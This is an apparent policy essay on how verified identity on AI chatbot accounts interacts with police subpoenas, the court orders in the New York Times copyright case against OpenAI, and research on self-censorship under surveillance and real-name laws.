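The FBI has also used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. Agents already knew who the suspect was and could specify the account. The warrant is sealed, so it is unclear which law the FBI relied on or how much xAI handed over.

Verification helps investigators identify the person behind a prompt, as the Maine investigators did, and find a known person's prompts, as the FBI did. An agent who starts with a suspect's name normally has to find out which email address or phone number the suspect used to sign up. If the company has verified its users' identities, it can search for the suspect by name and date of birth, even if he registered with an email address that nobody else knows about.

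Linking verified identity to chat logs might also increase the share of demands that succeed. OpenAI disclosed nothing in response to 78 of the 224 non-content requests it received in late 2025. Some of those probably failed because the police had not given enough information to find an account. If accounts were linked to verified identities, a legal name and date of birth would often be enough.

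### What a subpoena returns once a name is on file

Verification matters most for non-content requests, because a name is account data. In a hypothetical case, an anonymous blogger posts screenshots of a ChatGPT conversation. The screenshots show the account's email address, and a police officer wants to know who the blogger is.

If an account is unverified, an officer who subpoenas OpenAI receives a nickname, an email address and some IP addresses. A second subpoena, to the email provider, may produce a recovery phone number. A third, to the internet provider for one of the IP addresses, may identify a household of four people or a hotel. Each company may have deleted its records, and each may warn the user, who can then object.

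If OpenAI has a verified name for an account, police may need only one subpoena to identify the user. The subpoena doesn't require a judge's approval or a showing of probable cause.

Verification removes the delay, cost and chance of failure police face in identifying the person behind an account, but it gives them no new legal power. Those obstacles have protected people with free accounts, although no law was designed to provide that protection.

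It is less clear whether police could also use a subpoena to obtain the passport photo or a face template. The Stored Communications Act lists what police can obtain with a subpoena, and neither is on the list. Police would probably need at least a court order for them. If the Act does not cover AI companies, that requirement would not apply either.

An investigator who already has the text of a conversation, from a screenshot, a shared link or a leak, doesn't need a warrant for its content and sometimes lacks only the user's name. A non-content request provides that name. Strict rules for chats and looser rules for names made sense when the name on an account was often made up, but they fit less well once the company has checked it against a passport.

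### When the government wants to silence or exclude someone

Officials have used the rules above against critics as well as suspected criminals. Under the Stored Communications Act, an agency can demand a user's name and address with only an administrative subpoena, which it issues itself without a judge or grand jury.

In March 2017 US Customs and Border Protection cited a law about records of imported goods to demand that Twitter reveal who ran @ALT_USCIS, an anonymous account that criticised the government's immigration policy. Twitter sued, and the agency withdrew the demand the next day. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security used the same law to demand that Meta reveal who ran Facebook and Instagram accounts that posted sightings of immigration agents in a Pennsylvania county. It withdrew that demand too, after the person running the accounts challenged it in court.

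In both cases, the agencies withdrew their demands after someone challenged them, so no court ruled on whether the demands were legal. A challenge required the user to know about the demand or the company to object on the user's behalf. People who never heard about a similar demand, or couldn't afford a lawyer, wouldn't appear in the court records.

These cases are only an analogy for chatbots. Twitter and Instagram posts are public, so officials could read the criticism and lacked only a name. Chats are usually private, so an agency would first need to find a conversation that displeased it. It might find one through a leak or a shared link, or it might start with a known critic and look for something compromising in that person's chats. The second route would require a warrant for the content, which officials can get if the conversation is evidence of something that is a crime in their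 jurisdiction. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight demands about protests, abortion, gender-affirming care or a person's immigration status. OpenAI's published figures don't show whether it would.

Foreign governments can also demand chat logs. OpenAI may respond directly if the demand is valid in the requesting country and consistent with US law and international human-rights norms. Otherwise, the government has to go through diplomatic or treaty channels. This gives OpenAI grounds to refuse a government that wants to prosecute someone for being gay, for example. Users are less protected if the company has staff or a large business in that country and fears the consequences of refusing.

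A government can also use identity records for purposes unrelated to chats, such as restricting access by nationality. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it blocked everyone from both. An IP address shows roughly where someone is, so sorting users by it would misclassify a German in Boston and an American in Berlin.

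Verified records would make such an order much easier to carry out. A passport states its holder's nationality. Most American driving licences don't show citizenship, so Anthropic would still have to ask users who verified with a licence for another document, but it could add that step to its existing system instead of building a new one.

That would have been an improvement for American users, who would have kept their access. For foreign users, the result would have been the same in June and probably worse later. An order that shuts everyone out affects the government's own citizens and businesses, who have an interest in getting it reversed. An order that excludes only foreigners puts much less pressure on the government, so it can last longer, and officials may be more willing to issue another.

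### The case for giving police access

Chat logs can contain important evidence of serious crimes, so investigators have good reasons to want them. The administrator in the Maine case allegedly ran sites that distributed images of child abuse. In a case over a California fire that prosecutors connect to the Palisades Fire, the government cited a question the defendant allegedly asked ChatGPT about whether someone is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. A log can also help an innocent suspect, for instance by showing what they were doing at the time of a crime.

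Verified names would probably help police most in child abuse cases. OpenAI's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) are useful only if police can find the person responsible. Police may be unable to identify someone from a throwaway email address and a disguised IP address, but a verified name would give them a person to investigate that day. They would still have to establish that the account holder was the person typing.

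If a user threatens to attack a school tomorrow, the police may not have time for three rounds of subpoenas. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from ten in the previous six months. It disclosed data in only one of those ten and doesn't explain why. The other nine requests might have been weak, or OpenAI might have had nothing useful to give. In the second case, a verified name would have helped, although the address on a driving licence may be out of date.

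The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows a limit to the argument that verified identity helps police. OpenAI banned the shooter's account in June 2025, about eight months before the attack, but did not alert the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for that. A verified name would have told officers whom to visit, but only if OpenAI had alerted them. The shooter also later opened a second account.

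A stricter rule for names would preserve most of the benefit. Congress could require a judge's approval before a company reveals a verified identity to the police, with an emergency exception like the current one. The rule would not have hindered the Maine investigators, because they had a warrant. An agency trying to identify a critic would have to persuade a judge instead of just signing a form itself. OpenAI can't introduce this rule through its own policy, because a valid subpoena for a name is binding even if the company would prefer a warrant.

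## The court order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

A private lawsuit can force a company to keep chats that users have deleted, even when those users have nothing to do with the case. From May to September 2025, a federal court in New York barred OpenAI from erasing deleted ChatGPT conversations. In a separate dispute, the same court made OpenAI give 20 million other conversations, with names removed, to the plaintiffs' lawyers. Only a limited group could read the chats.

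*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar suits. The publishers claim that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models. They also claim that people use ChatGPT to read articles without paying for them, which made users' chats evidence in the lawsuits.

### Why the publishers wanted deleted chats

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting any chats. The magistrate judge, who handles disputes over evidence, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could anonymise the chats users wanted deleted or store them separately. By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without a court order, and the publishers argued that the number of deleted chats was significant. On 13 May the judge ordered OpenAI to keep all the chat data it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked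 it to delete and chats that privacy laws might require it to delete (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be more likely to delete those chats. If so, a sample of the remaining chats would understate how often this happened. For example, if users deleted 5% of ordinary chats but half of the chats in which they read articles, the rate in the remaining chats would be only about 53% of the true rate (0.5 ÷ 0.95).

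In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had no evidence for this theory. The company already had tens of billions of chats to sample from, and the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted preserved would be irrelevant to their claims. It had told the *Times* about its deletion rules in February 2024, and the newspaper didn't object until ten months later. The theory also didn't apply to OpenAI's API, where developers can't delete individual chats.

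District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, upheld the order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The inference is reasonable, but OpenAI could have tested it by comparing deleted chats with the rest. In May, Wang had told the two sides to arrange such a comparison, but it is unclear whether they finished it.

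Users had little say in any of this. The court refused, on procedural grounds, a request from outsiders to join the case and object.

### Who could still delete a chat

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most use of the API, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. The exemptions therefore mostly protected organisations with special contracts. People who used ChatGPT at home could remove a chat from their screen but couldn't make OpenAI erase it.

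The order also conflicted with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A company can refuse if it needs the data for legal claims, or if EU law or a member state's law requires it to keep the data. The second exception doesn't cover an American court order. OpenAI might have relied on the first, although it seems hard to justify keeping every European's deleted chats because a few might contain newspaper articles. When OpenAI addressed the question on its website, it said only that it was complying because it had to follow the law.

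In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise businesses that a conflict with privacy law will not by itself excuse deleting possible evidence. They expect courts to prefer that companies keep the data but set it aside.

### What happened to the chats OpenAI had kept

The two sides negotiated an end to the order, and the court approved their agreement on 9 October 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

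OpenAI says it still holds data from April to September 2025. The period probably starts before the 13 May order because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so some chats deleted in April still existed when the order was made. Only a small legal and security team can open the data, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI has given no date for erasing it. If the company still has the data in December 2026, it will have kept a chat deleted in June 2025 for a year and a half after the user deleted it, instead of the usual maximum of 30 days.

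For some people, the duty to preserve chats did not end. The publishers supplied a list of about 90 web domains, most of them news sites, and OpenAI searched for accounts associated with them. Under the agreement, it must continue to preserve those accounts' chats wherever the users are, so the British exemption doesn't cover a journalist at one of the two Liverpool news sites on the list. OpenAI could find the accounts only through information that linked them to an organisation, presumably email addresses.

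### The 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had kept in the normal course of business. OpenAI compresses old chats and says it can't search their text without decompressing them, so the two sides agreed to use a sample. In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats. They later asked the court for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

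OpenAI began to de-identify the sample, but in October it refused to hand over the whole sample. In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) said it had proposed searching the sample for keywords and for runs of words copied from articles, and giving the publishers only the chats that matched. Software would label the topics of the rest, so the publishers could study how people use ChatGPT without reading those chats.

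That proposal would have made a large difference to users. The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats were related to their articles, or 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November, and on 3 December she refused to reconsider. She found that the other chats mattered too, because OpenAI's defence relies partly on the claim that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the publishers' work. This is a good reason to let the publishers check how people use ChatGPT, but it is less clear why they needed the full text of all 20 million chats. OpenAI complained that Wang never addressed its proposal.

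eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered To Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang pointed to "multiple layers of protection" for privacy. OpenAI had de-identified the chats, a protective order restricted what the recipients could do with them, and only lawyers and approved experts could read them. Wang also noted that the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of chats OpenAI keeps.

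OpenAI replied that removing names doesn't make a conversation harmless. Its process for removing identifying information was not designed to remove medical details, finances or business secrets that don't directly identify anyone. The company's lawyers reminded the court that two of the *Times*'s own reporters had traced Thelma Arnold from AOL's search logs. The lawyers also pointed out that the court had refused to make the *Times* hand over its staff's chats with a tool built on OpenAI's models. The newspaper had been able to argue for its staff's privacy in court, but ChatGPT users had to rely on OpenAI, the company being sued, to argue for theirs.

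Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He could overturn them only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, given the size of the sample, the de-identification and the protective order.

OpenAI had relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court blocked the wholesale disclosure of wiretapped phone calls. Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, as Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) explains. That reasoning would apply even more clearly to a passport photo. Stein also held that Wang did not have to choose the least burdensome way of providing the evidence, according to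 National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has complied. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the *Times*'s outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hired would have access to the chats. Wang had also told OpenAI to give the same chats to a group of authors who are suing the company.

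Claude users are in a similar position. Anthropic agreed to hand over five million prompts and replies in a copyright case brought by music publishers, and Wang cited that case in her first order.

In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, blames OpenAI for having so many chats to hand over, saying that companies wouldn't collect all this data if they cared about privacy. That is partly unfair, because many users want to reread their old chats. But OpenAI chose to keep ordinary chats until the user deletes them, and a court can only order a company to produce what it has.

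### More logs and a request for sanctions

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more chats. They date from before the company added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these chats as anonymous and "recently discovered". The two sides were due to discuss privacy protections at a confidential meeting that week.

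The three sets of chats are easy to confuse:

| | Chats under the preservation order | First sample | Additional chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Not published | 20 million | 88 million |
| Period | April to September 2025 | December 2022 to November 2024 | Before OpenAI added its filter |
| Includes deleted chats | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Who can read them | A small team at OpenAI | The other side's lawyers and consultants | Not published |

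The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the first sample left out deleted and temporary chats. The months of forced preservation therefore added nothing to the 20 million chats the publishers received.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence. They say the company concealed for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's output for their articles (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the publishers rely partly on an OpenAI employee's testimony. They also allege that OpenAI made the data it delivered unusable for analysis (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*).

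If OpenAI did have such tools, it might have been able to pick out the relevant chats before anyone asked for millions of unrelated ones. But these are one side's allegations, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled on them. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that, in the wider case, the two sides were still waiting at the start of November 2026 for a decision on whether training on the articles was fair use.

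### If an order covered identity records too

The 2025 order applied to prompts and replies and did not mention ID documents. The publishers were suing OpenAI, not its users, so OpenAI had no reason to give them any names. The case shows that a court can override a company's promise to delete chats when people the user has never dealt with ask it to, but not that a court would order a company to keep passports or link them to conversations.

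A different kind of case could make identity records relevant. If parents sued a chatbot company for letting children into adult conversations, the company's defence might depend on what its age checks showed. Either side could then ask the court to preserve the results, and perhaps the ID photos and selfies used in the checks. Persona would probably hold the images, but American rules on evidence also cover records that a company controls and someone else stores.

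Under its seven-day deletion rule, Persona should hold only about a week's worth of documents from OpenAI's age checks. If a similar order covered these documents and lasted 136 days, as the 2025 order did, Persona would end up with about 143 days' worth, roughly 20 times as many as usual, and a thief who broke in could take all of them. If the court treated the documents as it treated the chats, Persona would have to keep the ones it had already saved even after the order stopped applying to new ones.

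Users would also lose the ability to break the link themselves. Normally, someone who regrets a conversation can delete it, and a month later her verified name no longer leads to it. If a court ordered OpenAI to preserve the chat, the account record and the ID, her name would still lead to the deleted conversation. The police could then seek both, because OpenAI may open preserved data to comply with a valid warrant.

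De-identification, which both judges relied on, would help little with ID documents. A chat about a newspaper article is still useful evidence without the user's name, but a passport scan without the name, number and face proves almost nothing. A judge could instead order the company to keep only the result and date of each check, and let Persona delete the images. That would be enough for many cases, though probably not for one about whether a particular child had used a parent's licence.

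Preserving a record is also different from disclosing it. Lawyers who wanted users' names would have to explain why they needed them, and they couldn't rely on the reasoning in the *Times* case, which depended on OpenAI having removed the names. They might succeed if they had found a suspicious chat and wanted to question its author.

### Requests for one person's chats

Lawyers can also request one person's chats, for instance in a divorce or a dispute with an employer. OpenAI published its rules for these civil requests in April 2026. The request must come from one of two courts in California, or a California court must first recognise it. It should specify the records and the period, and give enough information to find the account, such as an email address. OpenAI says it will notify the user before disclosing anything, where the law allows. Requests about users in the European Economic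 Area or Switzerland go to its Irish company.

If the user is the other party in the lawsuit, OpenAI may refuse to hand over the chats until the lawyers have tried to get them from the user directly. In most divorces, then, a wife who wanted her husband's chats would first ask the court to make him produce them. He can log in to his own account, so it makes little difference whether OpenAI has verified his identity.

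Verification matters more if he denies having an account. OpenAI warns that it may not be able to find an account from a name, phone number, IP address or home address alone. If he had verified the account, OpenAI could search by his legal name and date of birth, as it could for the police. Verification would also help an employer find a former engineer's private account to see whether she had pasted in company code.

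A private litigant who finds the account may still not get the conversations. Courts have generally read the Stored Communications Act as barring companies from giving private litigants the content of users' messages without consent, but the Act lets companies give them account data such as names. So in civil cases too, the verified name has less protection than the chat. The chat would lose this protection if courts decided that the Act doesn't cover chatbots.

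When a request targets a particular person's chats, that person has a good chance of hearing about it in time to object. A New York judge blocked one such subpoena in June 2026. The people whose conversations are among the 20 million had no chance to object, and because the names were removed, most of them will never know that a lawyer could read what they wrote.

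## Studies of self-censorship under surveillance and real-name rules

Linking names to chats can do harm even if nobody steals, sells or demands the records, because people may stop asking lawful questions for fear of being watched. No published study has compared what verified and unverified users ask a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from studies of Wikipedia readers and Google users after the 2013 revelations of American surveillance, surveys about monitoring, and studies of internet users in South Korea and China, whose governments imposed real-name rules.

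### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

On 6 June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies. PRISM had been running for years, but the public learned of it only that month, which gave researchers a natural experiment on the effects of that knowledge.

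Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all. He chose articles that matched terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average was 2.62 out of 5, so even these topics made people only moderately nervous.

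Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the disclosures than before. Because a slow decline could produce the same result, Penney fitted one straight line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after:

views = a + b × month + c × (1 from June 2013, 0 before) + d × (months since June 2013)

In this equation, c is the sudden change in June and d is the change in the monthly trend. Penney left out the article on Hamas, whose readership had soared during two wars in Gaza. For the other 47 articles, c was a loss of 693,617 views, or 24% of May's total. The monthly trend changed from a gain of 41,421 views to a loss of 26,092.

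English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its views that June, which leaves a drop of roughly 10% that a chilling effect could explain. Penney then compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles on related subjects that were unlikely to worry anyone, such as government security agencies and bridges. The second column corrects for the tendency of each month's views to resemble the previous month's.

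| Articles | Change in June 2013 | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | −26% | −25% |
| 23 on domestic security | −19% | −7% |
| 34 on infrastructure | −2% | Not given |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. Views of the terrorism articles fell 7 percentage points more than views of the security articles before the correction, and 18 points more after it. The gap with the infrastructure articles is 24 points. Penney describes the 19% fall in views of the security articles as not statistically significant, but his table gives a p-value of 0.01, which normally counts as significant. The fall is no longer significant after the correction.

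### The dispute over Penney's result

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's research in a lawsuit against the NSA. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to review it. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he objected that 35 of the 48 articles had reached their highest readership before May 2013, so the disclosures could not have caused their decline. This objection is weak because an article that peaked during a news event in 2012 could still lose readers in June 2013.

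Salzberg's better point is that total views peaked in April, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. If the bombing sent people to articles about explosives in April and May, readership would have dropped in June even if nobody was afraid of the NSA. Views also dipped in the summer of 2012, so part of the decline may be seasonal.

Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, tested whether the break fitted best in March, April, May or June. He left out one month at a time and checked how well each version of the model predicted the data. June fitted better in 46 of 48 comparisons. But a burst of interest that lasted through April and May would also make June the best-fitting date for a drop, so this test can't rule out the bombing as the cause. The sensitivity ratings can't rule it out either, because the four topics that people rated most sensitive were improvised explosive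 devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, which a bombing would lead people to read about.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, points out that Penney counted only desktop views at a time when readers were switching to phones. The gradual switch could explain some of the downward trend after June, but it wouldn't cause a sudden drop, and the security articles showed no significant change in trend. Salzberg found no long-term decline in data running to 2018. Penney replied that those figures included phone views and so were not comparable with his.

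The judge ruled for the government in December 2019. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Judge dismisses Wikimedia case against NSA over Upstream surveillance*, he noted that Penney's data ended before Wikimedia sued, and that readers had reacted to news about NSA surveillance in general, not to the programme in dispute. He did not base the ruling on a finding that readers' behaviour was unchanged.

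### Google searches

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) dealt with some of these problems by comparing many search terms in the same weeks. They collected Google's index of weekly search volume for 282 terms in the United States and ten other countries during 2013. Some terms came from the Homeland Security list. Volunteers suggested others that would be embarrassing but of no interest to the government, and the 50 most popular searches of the year served as a rough control. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the government or with a friend.

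The model compared searches for sensitive and ordinary terms after 6 June, controlling for each term's usual popularity, each country's overall search volume and anything that affected all searches in a given week. Searches for terms with an above-average risk of getting the searcher in trouble with the government fell by 2.07 index points across all countries and 3.28 in the United States.

These numbers are hard to turn into percentages because Google publishes a relative index, not a count of searches. Marthews and Tucker put the overall fall at roughly 10%. The average index was 13.3, so 2.07 points would be nearly 16% of it. Tucker's earlier summary for Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, gave about 5% for the United States. Whichever figure is right, people did not abandon sensitive searches. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a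 report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

The researchers repeated the analysis on 2012 data, using a June date on which nothing relevant had happened, and found no effect. That makes a seasonal explanation much less likely. They also found a fall when they used only the five weeks on either side of the disclosures. That period begins more than two weeks after the Boston bombing, in early May, so it excludes the heaviest news coverage. Lingering interest in the bombing could still have inflated the May figures, but this evidence is better than the Wikipedia study's.

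Outside the United States, searches for embarrassing terms that might cause trouble with a friend also fell. Tucker gave "eating disorder" as an example. Americans' searches for such terms showed no significant change. These findings matter more for chatbots than the result for "dirty bomb", because people are far more likely to ask about their health than about weapons.

Some people may have found the same information elsewhere. Penney could not check this for Wikipedia readers. Switching to a more private search engine can explain only a little of the fall in Google searches, since DuckDuckGo, the best-known alternative, had just 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

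Pew Research Center (2015) found that nearly nine in ten American adults had heard at least a bit about the surveillance programmes Snowden disclosed, but only 31% had heard a lot. If that 31% accounted for all of a 10% fall in sensitive reading or searching, they would have had to cut theirs by about a third. Everyone who photographs a passport for a chatbot company knows about the identity check, so its effect per user could be larger. It could also be smaller, because the company presents the check as a way to prevent abuse, whereas newspapers presented PRISM as spying.

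### Surveys, experiments and interviews

In surveys, people can say why they hold back, which traffic data can't show. In November 2013, 28% of the American writers who answered a survey by the writers' organisation PEN said they had censored themselves because of the disclosures about NSA surveillance. Writers who cared about surveillance were probably more likely to reply.

*Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) asked American internet users how they would respond to several hypothetical threats, including government surveillance. According to a Wikimedia Foundation presentation, 78% said government surveillance chilled their speech online. This is far more than the 5% to 10% falls in actual searching and reading, but the figures measure different things. Someone who becomes slightly more careful counts fully towards the 78% but may search and read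 almost as much as before.

Penney also found a secondary chilling effect, in which people held back after someone else in their social network received a legal notice. If the same is true of chatbots, one well-publicised arrest based on a chat log could lead many users who are not under investigation to hold back.

Other survey results suggest less self-censorship. Keller, in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, cites a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7% believed the government was monitoring them, yet 89.1% said they had not changed what they did online. People who fear surveillance may not admit to a stranger that they have changed their habits. Even so, most of those who felt watched apparently carried on as before, perhaps because they had nothing to hide or because giving up the internet would have been too great a loss.

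Experiments can separate the effect of monitoring from differences between the people who worry about it. In an experiment published in 2016 with about 250 participants, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded a randomly chosen group that the government might monitor what they did online. She then showed everyone a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes against Islamic State and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. The reminder made participants less willing to speak if they considered surveillance justified and thought most people disagreed with them. But Stoycheff measured intentions, and her participants were deciding whether to express an opinion in front of other people, an audience that someone asking a chatbot about a rash doesn't have.

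*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), the closest study of chatbots, is based on interviews with American women who had used AI for questions about sexual and reproductive health. Nine worried that the government could access conversations about subjects such as abortion. Some thought that their location or certain keywords might cause a chat to be flagged as criminal. One said of abortion that the AI "knows that it's not legal here".

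Yet 15 of the women felt comfortable or neutral about using AI for these questions. Some probably worried about the government but still valued a quick answer that no doctor or relative would hear about. The researchers interviewed only women who already used AI this way, so the sample excluded anyone too frightened to ask. The interviews can therefore show which fears might keep people away, but not how many people stay away.

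Chat logs show that many users hold back very little. About a third of the messages that Zaman and Garimella collected from ChatGPT users contained personal information. However, those users had not necessarily verified their identity, and some may have felt safe because they hadn't.

### South Korea's real-name law

From July 2007, South Korea required websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors to verify users' identities before letting them post. It lowered the threshold to 100,000 in 2009. Users could still post under a nickname, but the website had to be able to link the nickname to a real person, usually through the resident registration number, a permanent identifier that every citizen has.

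The law was meant to reduce abusive comments, but at first it did so only slightly. The country's communications regulator reported that malicious comments fell from 13.9% to 13.0% of all comments in the year after the law took effect.

Daegon Cho, then a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how real-name rules affected comments on South Korean political discussion sites. He found that participation fell only in the short term, while swearing and other hostile language fell and stayed lower. This is some of the best evidence that real-name rules can improve behaviour and that people get used to them. But because Cho counted comments, his totals can't show whether people kept posting but avoided criticising the government or talking about their own lives.

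In July 2011 hackers stole the records of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, a web portal and a social network owned by the same company. South Korea had about 50 million people at the time. The records included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers. The real-name law was partly to blame because it gave large sites a legal reason to keep identifying their users, but Korean websites had commonly asked for these numbers before 2007.

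On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down. The judges found that it restricted freedom of expression without clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts. They noted that users had moved to foreign websites, that people without a registration number had trouble taking part, and that collecting identity data exposed everyone to leaks. They also thought the authorities could deal with abusive posts less intrusively, such as by tracing the author afterwards.

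The benefits of Korea's real-name law apply only weakly to chatbots. Having a name on file may deter someone from insulting a stranger in a public forum, but a private question to a chatbot usually has no victim. The law's harms are more applicable, especially the breach, since both arrangements store names with what people typed. But the law covered posting and not reading, so it provides no evidence about how people look for information after verifying their identity.

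### China's identity rules

China has gone much further than South Korea did. Under its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, people must provide their real identity to get a phone number or internet connection, or to use messaging and publishing services. Most Chinese apps let people sign up with a phone number, and the phone company knows whose number it is. A chatbot company can therefore often trace its users' legal names through their phone numbers, without collecting ID documents.

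China has separate rules for AI. Since January 2023, it has required providers of "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter text, images, audio and video, to verify their users' real identities. An April 2023 draft of its generative AI rules repeated that requirement. The final version, which took effect that August, left it out but kept the other laws in force.

In July 2025 the government launched a national network identity service. People who register receive a "network number" and a digital certificate. Apps can then confirm through the state system that users are real, normally without seeing their name or ID number. Registration is officially voluntary.

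This arrangement could make private companies' databases less dangerous, because a thief who broke into a chatbot company would find chats and network numbers but no passports. It does not protect users from the government, which holds the register that connects each number to a person and might also learn which services someone verifies with.

Hardly anything is known about how real-name rules affect what people ask AI. The official China Internet Network Information Center counted more than 500 million users of generative AI in mid-2025, so the rules have not prevented widespread use of chatbots. They may still stop people from asking about certain things. If a study found that Chinese users avoid political questions, it would be hard to show that identity checks were the cause, because Chinese chatbots also refuse many of those questions, and users know that the police can punish people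 for what they write online.

### Who holds back, and who is meant to

The people with the most to lose from having chat logs linked to their identity are those whose lawful questions would look bad to someone with power over them. A woman planning to leave a violent husband might ask how to hide money. Someone whose visa has expired might ask whether a hospital will report him. A tenant might ask whether she broke the law by withholding rent. An abuser, an immigration officer or a landlord's lawyer could use these questions against them.

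These users also tend to have fewer alternatives. A company director with a legal problem can call a lawyer, whose advice is normally privileged, but someone who can't afford a lawyer may have only the chatbot. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reports that journalists, lawyers, writers and American Muslims have substantially changed how they work and live because of surveillance. A small average effect can therefore hide a large one among the people who most need privacy. If a tenth of users ask about such things and half of those users stop asking, the total number of users asking anything might fall by no more than 5%.

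Defenders of identity checks can reply that the checks are meant to deter some people, such as those planning a poisoning or a fraud. Some of the readers who stayed away from Wikipedia's article on car bombs may have had bad intentions, and deterring them would be a benefit.

The same check deters both people planning violence and people with lawful questions. The 47 articles in Penney's study had about 2.9 million views in May 2013, so a 10% fall would be about 290,000 views a month. If one view in 10,000 came from someone planning violence, there would be 290 such views. Even if fear of surveillance prevented all of them, 99.9% of the lost views would have been lawful. Deterrence might still be worthwhile if one of those 290 views would have led to a bombing, but any such benefit has to come from preventing crimes, because most of the sensitive questions deterred would be lawful.

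A company can reduce the harm by checking only a few users, as Anthropic says it does, because users who have never seen a verification prompt have less reason to worry. But users who see one may think something they typed triggered it, even if the check was routine, and become more cautious than users of a service that verifies everyone at sign-up.

### An experiment that could settle the question

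An AI company could measure the chilling effect directly by assigning new users at random to verified or unverified accounts and comparing how often each group asks sensitive but lawful questions. Random assignment would solve the main problem with the 2013 studies, because events such as a bombing, a war or school holidays would affect both groups equally.

Three groups would be better than two:

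1. The first group signs up with an email address.
2. The second shows an ID and takes a selfie, and the company keeps the link between the verified name and the chats.
3. The third goes through the same check, but the company then deletes the identity record and tells the user so.

Comparing the first two groups would measure the full effect of verification, including the effort of finding a passport. The second and third groups make the same effort, so any difference between them would come from the link itself. Some people in the third group wouldn't believe the company, so the comparison would probably understate the link's effect.

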